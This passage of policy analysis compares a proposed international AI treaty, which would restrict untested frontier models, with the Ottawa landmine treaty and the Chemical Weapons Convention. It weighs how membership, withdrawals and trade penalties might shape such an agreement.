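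Members had a more definite effect within their own territory. Norway, Italy and Spain got the United States to remove the mines it stored there. Germany and Japan decided that American mines were outside their jurisdiction and let them stay. An AI treaty could work similarly if members refused to host or buy untested models, although each would have to apply the rule to American companies as well as its own.

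The treaty also saved lives even though the leading powers did not join. Members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, before new wars increased them again. Members could achieve this because many of the mines belonged to them or lay in their soil. These countries own very little frontier AI, so a promise to control their own systems would remove much less of the danger.

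Even committed members may leave a treaty when a state outside it threatens them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew from the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, because they feared Russia. Finland helped to launch the Call for Control eight months after it withdrew. A government that gave up certain AI systems might likewise reverse its decision if Russia or China used such systems against it.

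The Ottawa treaty had no trade penalties, so it is a poor test of Amadori's plan. He and his co-authors point instead to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. American chemical companies stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, so they lobbied the Senate, which approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect. But Washington had helped write the treaty, had signed it in 1993 and was already destroying its own chemical weapons. The trade penalties helped a willing government overcome opposition at home, whereas an AI coalition would use them against a government that does not want the agreement.
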